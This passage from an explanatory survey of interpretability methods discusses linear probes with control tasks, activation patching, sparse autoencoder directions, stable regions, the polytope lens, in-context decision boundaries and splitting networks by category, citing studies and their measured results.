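Ma and Wolfinger tested whether linear probes could separate words for animals from words for plants. They represented each word with numbers derived from Phi-2's output layer, and the probes had an average error of 11.1% over 500 runs. When they mixed the two sets of words at random, the error rose to 48%, so the representations of the two sets do differ. But shuffling removes every difference between the sets, so this control can't show whether the probes relied on meaning or on something else, such as how common the words are.

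A stricter control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label throughout training and testing. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing words. If it scores almost as high on this task as on the real labels, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about how the model organizes its activations. Controls can also catch errors in geometric claims. Ma and Wolfinger report that Golechha and colleagues found in 2025 that orthogonal directions and polytopes, which earlier work had linked to the meanings of concepts, also appear for random, meaningless sets of words.

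A probe can pass every control even if the model doesn't use the distinction the probe detects. The investigator chose the labels and the probe learned its own boundary between them, so its success shows only that the distinction can be read from the activations.

In the sonar network with 12 hidden units, the answer depends only on D, a single weighted sum of the units' responses. A hidden point can therefore move in 11 of the 12 dimensions without changing the answer. If those 11 dimensions contained clear information about the aspect angle, a probe could read the angle almost perfectly, even though that information would not affect whether the network answers "mine" or "rock".

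To find out whether a model uses a distinction, an experimenter has to change the model's activations. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes as expected. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui combined patching with probes to test whether a model completing a rhyming couplet has already prepared the rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line. Linear probes could read the rhyme there in all three model families they tested, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

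Most of the probe results have a simpler explanation than planning ahead, although on their own they would have suggested that all three families plan. The last word of the first line already determines the rhyme, so a probe could succeed just because the activations still contain information about that word.

Patching has weaknesses too. A patch may have no effect because the model stores the same information in several places or uses it at a position the experimenter didn't alter. If a patch does have an effect, the copied activation may have carried other information besides the intended distinction.

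### Directions and sparse features

A probe needs labels for every category. Another approach assumes that a model represents each feature of a text as a direction in activation space, with more of the feature farther along the direction. The simplest way to find such a direction is to collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and average the differences between their activations.

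A sparse autoencoder finds many directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the d's are directions from a large dictionary and nearly all the f's are zero for any one activation. People then look at the texts that make a given f large and try to name what they have in common. Since several f's can be positive at once, these categories overlap, unlike decision regions. A text can be both about poverty and about a woman.

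A sparse autoencoder's lack of a feature for some category is poor evidence that the model lacks the category. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in many networks, especially in biology and vision, 50 to 95% of the autoencoder's features can end up unused. This happens because a few activation dimensions have large values for every input, and subtracting the average activation before training the autoencoder solves the problem.

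It is harder to establish that the directions matter to the model itself. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared the effect of moving along one direction with the effect of moving along a mixture of two. They rotated activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and recorded how far they had to go before the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. Let u and v be the distances moved along the two directions, each as a fraction of the distance that direction needs on its own. They fitted the curve

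uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle in these units and neither direction is special. If p is larger, a mixture of the two directions has to go beyond the circle before the model reacts.

| Directions | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between paired texts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Search for the largest effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
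| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The effect is small. With p = 2.42, an even mixture has to go about 6% farther than with p = 2. But the result for paired texts also appeared in five other models, and the comparison with random texts is a strict control, because those directions come from the same kind of averaging and differ only in that the texts in each random pair share no concept. An earlier paper, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), pointed out that some previous baselines were unfair because they compared moving an activation toward another one, which partly subtracts the original activation, with moving it in directions that subtract nothing.

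A value of p above 2 would make sense if models store more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so every active feature produces weak false signals along others. A model that reacts more to single features than to mixtures would suppress some of this noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a small artificial network whose true features they knew, and found p between 3 and 3.4. For directions that only roughly matched the true features, p was between 2.3 and 2.6, so the directions found in language models may also be imprecise.

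They also searched for directions with the highest p, but in preliminary tests this turned up directions that did not otherwise behave like features. When they steered the model along the poverty direction, it continued "The other day I met someone who" with a person too poor to buy food. They note that such a result doesn't establish on its own that the direction is one of the model's features.

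### Stable regions

If later layers suppress small disturbances, activations should sit in areas where small changes have almost no effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for such areas in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They recorded the activation after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, then replaced the first prompt's activation with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two. For each point, they measured how far the model's final activation had moved.

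For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very", the final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly even rate throughout. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights showed almost none.

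These stable regions resemble decision regions, which end where a different token becomes the most probable. But a stable region ends where the output starts changing quickly, and what counts as quickly is partly a matter of choice. The output can also change a lot while the most probable token stays the same.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but the regions they found one layer into the model may be categories of tokens more than of meaning. The pairs with the most even change always had the same last token, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps had different ones. Pairs with the same last token often had little else in common, such as "And when the" and "how much I am in the". After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token. In one model, however, jumps still appeared when the researchers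 made the change after the seventh layer, although they were smoother.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced the jumps through GPT-2 Large and found that they became steeper with each layer. They then fixed the output of each block at its average while they moved the activation. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the flat areas completely. Apparently, the MLP blocks squeeze and stretch the space much as the sonar network's sigmoids do, and the effect grows stronger over many layers.

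*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested whether sparse features could account for this behavior. Moving toward a real activation changed the output sooner, and at a more consistent point, than moving toward a random one. Artificial activations built from sparse features gave results closer to those of real activations, especially when they also copied some of the ways real activations combine features. The match was still incomplete, so a list of feature directions and strengths seems to leave out something that affects where the jumps occur.

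### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed describing activations by the linear region, or polytope, they fall in. They give each activation a code, with a 1 for each later hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and measure the distance between two activations by counting the differences between their codes. Neighboring regions differ in only one unit, so the network usually computes similar functions in them. The researchers therefore look for a category in a group of similar codes.

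In GPT-2 small, an automatic clustering method produced groups that mostly had one recognizable meaning. One early group contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained different terms for patients in medical trials. This result is notable because the codes discard the sizes of all the activations, but it is weaker as evidence for the polytope lens because clustering the original activations also produced mostly recognizable groups.

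The clearest measurements come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Black and colleagues counted the differences between two images' codes and divided that count by the distance between the images' activations. Pairs from different categories had slightly more differences per unit of distance than pairs from the same category. The gap was highly statistically significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), grew in later layers, and did not appear in an untrained network. Shinkle and Heimersheim found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Large, where hidden units switched at a higher rate at the edge between two flat areas.

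Single linear regions are poor categories. In the ReLU version of the two-input network, the mines (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) have different codes, while the rock (0.2, 0.2) has the same code as the first mine. In a language model, the regions are also extremely small. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recorded 220,738 samples in a transformer with only two layers and found 67,313 different codes in the first layer and 145,834 in the second, or about 1.5 samples per code in the second layer. Janiak and colleagues saw hundreds or thousands of units in one layer change sign between two prompts, although the output usually jumped only once.

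The categories therefore depend on how researchers group the regions. Ma and Wolfinger group them by token. Their "Geometric Lens" takes an activation from the middle of the model and runs it through the remaining layers while blocking all information from other positions. The most probable output token becomes the activation's label, so every point in every layer belongs to one token's category. This method needs no training, but the model doesn't perform this calculation in normal use, when the remaining layers also receive information from the rest of the text.

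Other methods can also use measurements of linear regions. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) uses the geometry of these regions to recognize toxic text. But if a detector learns from examples that people have labeled toxic or harmless, it is a probe with unusual inputs, and the same doubts apply to it as to other probes.

Black and colleagues also tested whether an activation's meaning depends on its direction or on the linear region it falls in. Lengthening the activation for a picture of a cougar, without changing its direction, made InceptionV1 classify it as a cheetah, so direction alone does not determine meaning. The polytope lens predicts that such changes happen where many linear regions meet, but many happened far from the origin, where there were few borders to cross. The researchers also found directions in GPT-2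 small that kept mostly one meaning across many linear regions. They remain unsure whether the polytope lens is worth its extra complexity. These results suggest that directions are a good first description but fail when activations become unusually large or small.

### Using a language model as a classifier

Researchers can also ask a model to classify inputs and map its answers, without searching its activations. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote labeled points from a plane into a prompt as pairs of numbers, then asked for the label of a new point. They compared only the model's scores for the two label tokens. For each map, they repeated the question for all 2,500 points on a 50 × 50 grid.

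They tested open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Given 128 examples of two categories that a straight line could separate, six of the models produced ragged boundaries, with patches of one category inside the other. Larger models were usually more accurate but did not produce smoother boundaries. More examples also raised accuracy without removing the patches. A test of 100 points can easily miss these patches: if 2% of the grid is wrong, the map has 50 stray points but the test has only about two.

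The sonar network's weights fix its boundary, but a language model's boundary also depends on the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, shuffling the same 32 examples in the prompt changed the map of the boundary, and so did renaming the labels, even with meaningless names such as "Foo" and "Bar". One set of weights can therefore produce a huge number of classifiers, and a map describes only one of them.

Further training on 1,000 similar tasks made the boundaries smoother, provided it changed the attention or input layers and not just the output layer. These models are all old now, so the maps are not a good guide to current models' behavior. Points written as digits are also an unusual input for a language model. Zhao and colleagues also found uneven boundaries for ordinary text, but only in a two-dimensional projection, which can mislead.

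Most answers from a language model are longer than one token. *Decision Potential Surface* treats every possible sequence of tokens as a separate output category. For one version of the Qwen-3 model, the number of these categories has about 170,000 digits. To measure how close a prompt is to a boundary, the method uses

(log P₁ − log P₂)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely sequences. The result is zero when they tie. Nobody can check every sequence, so the method samples a limited number of answers and compares the two most probable ones in the sample.

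This makes the boundary measurable, but it may not be the boundary people care about. If the two most likely answers are "Yes." and "Yes, it is.", a prompt can lie exactly on the boundary even though both answers mean yes. Mapping meanings would first require combining all the sequences that mean the same thing.

### Splitting a network along its categories

A network with separate categories might also have separate parts that compute them. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* by making one smaller network for each category. A training procedure chooses which of the original hidden units each smaller network keeps, and the weights of those units stay the same. The combined answer is the category whose network gives the highest score.

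To pass, the combined system had to disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs near the boundary, even after allowing for sampling error. These inputs were the fifth where the original's two highest scores were closest. Each part also had to drop at least 30% of the units, and no two parts could share more than half of the units that either of them used. Without this last condition, copying the whole network for each category would count as a split.

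The table shows results for BERT-small, a small language model that the researchers had trained further to sort texts by topic.

| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap between parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 topics (DBPedia-14), trained selection | 5.2% | 36% | pass |
| 4 topics (AG News), trained selection | 21.3% | 40% | fail |
| 14 topics, removing individual weights | 1.0% | 99% | fail |
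| 14 topics, removing whole units by a standard rule | 38.0% | 99% | fail |

Removing individual weights preserved the boundary best, but only because every part was almost the same network. The approach also failed on two image classifiers. Whenever the researchers made the parts more distinct, the boundary changed too much.

Lee and colleagues' method worked on only one of two language tasks, so their results don't fully support the conclusion in their abstract that language transformers largely preserve their boundaries when split. The successful split was also uneven. For one of the 14 topics, the small network disagreed with the original on 51% of the inputs near the boundary, though the other parts often compensated for its mistakes in the combined answer.

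A successful split has the same limitation as a successful probe. Because training determined the parts, the result shows that separate groups of units can reproduce the boundaries, but not that the original network computes its categories separately. A more direct test would be to switch off one topic's units in the original network and check whether it can no longer recognize that topic but still recognizes the other 13.
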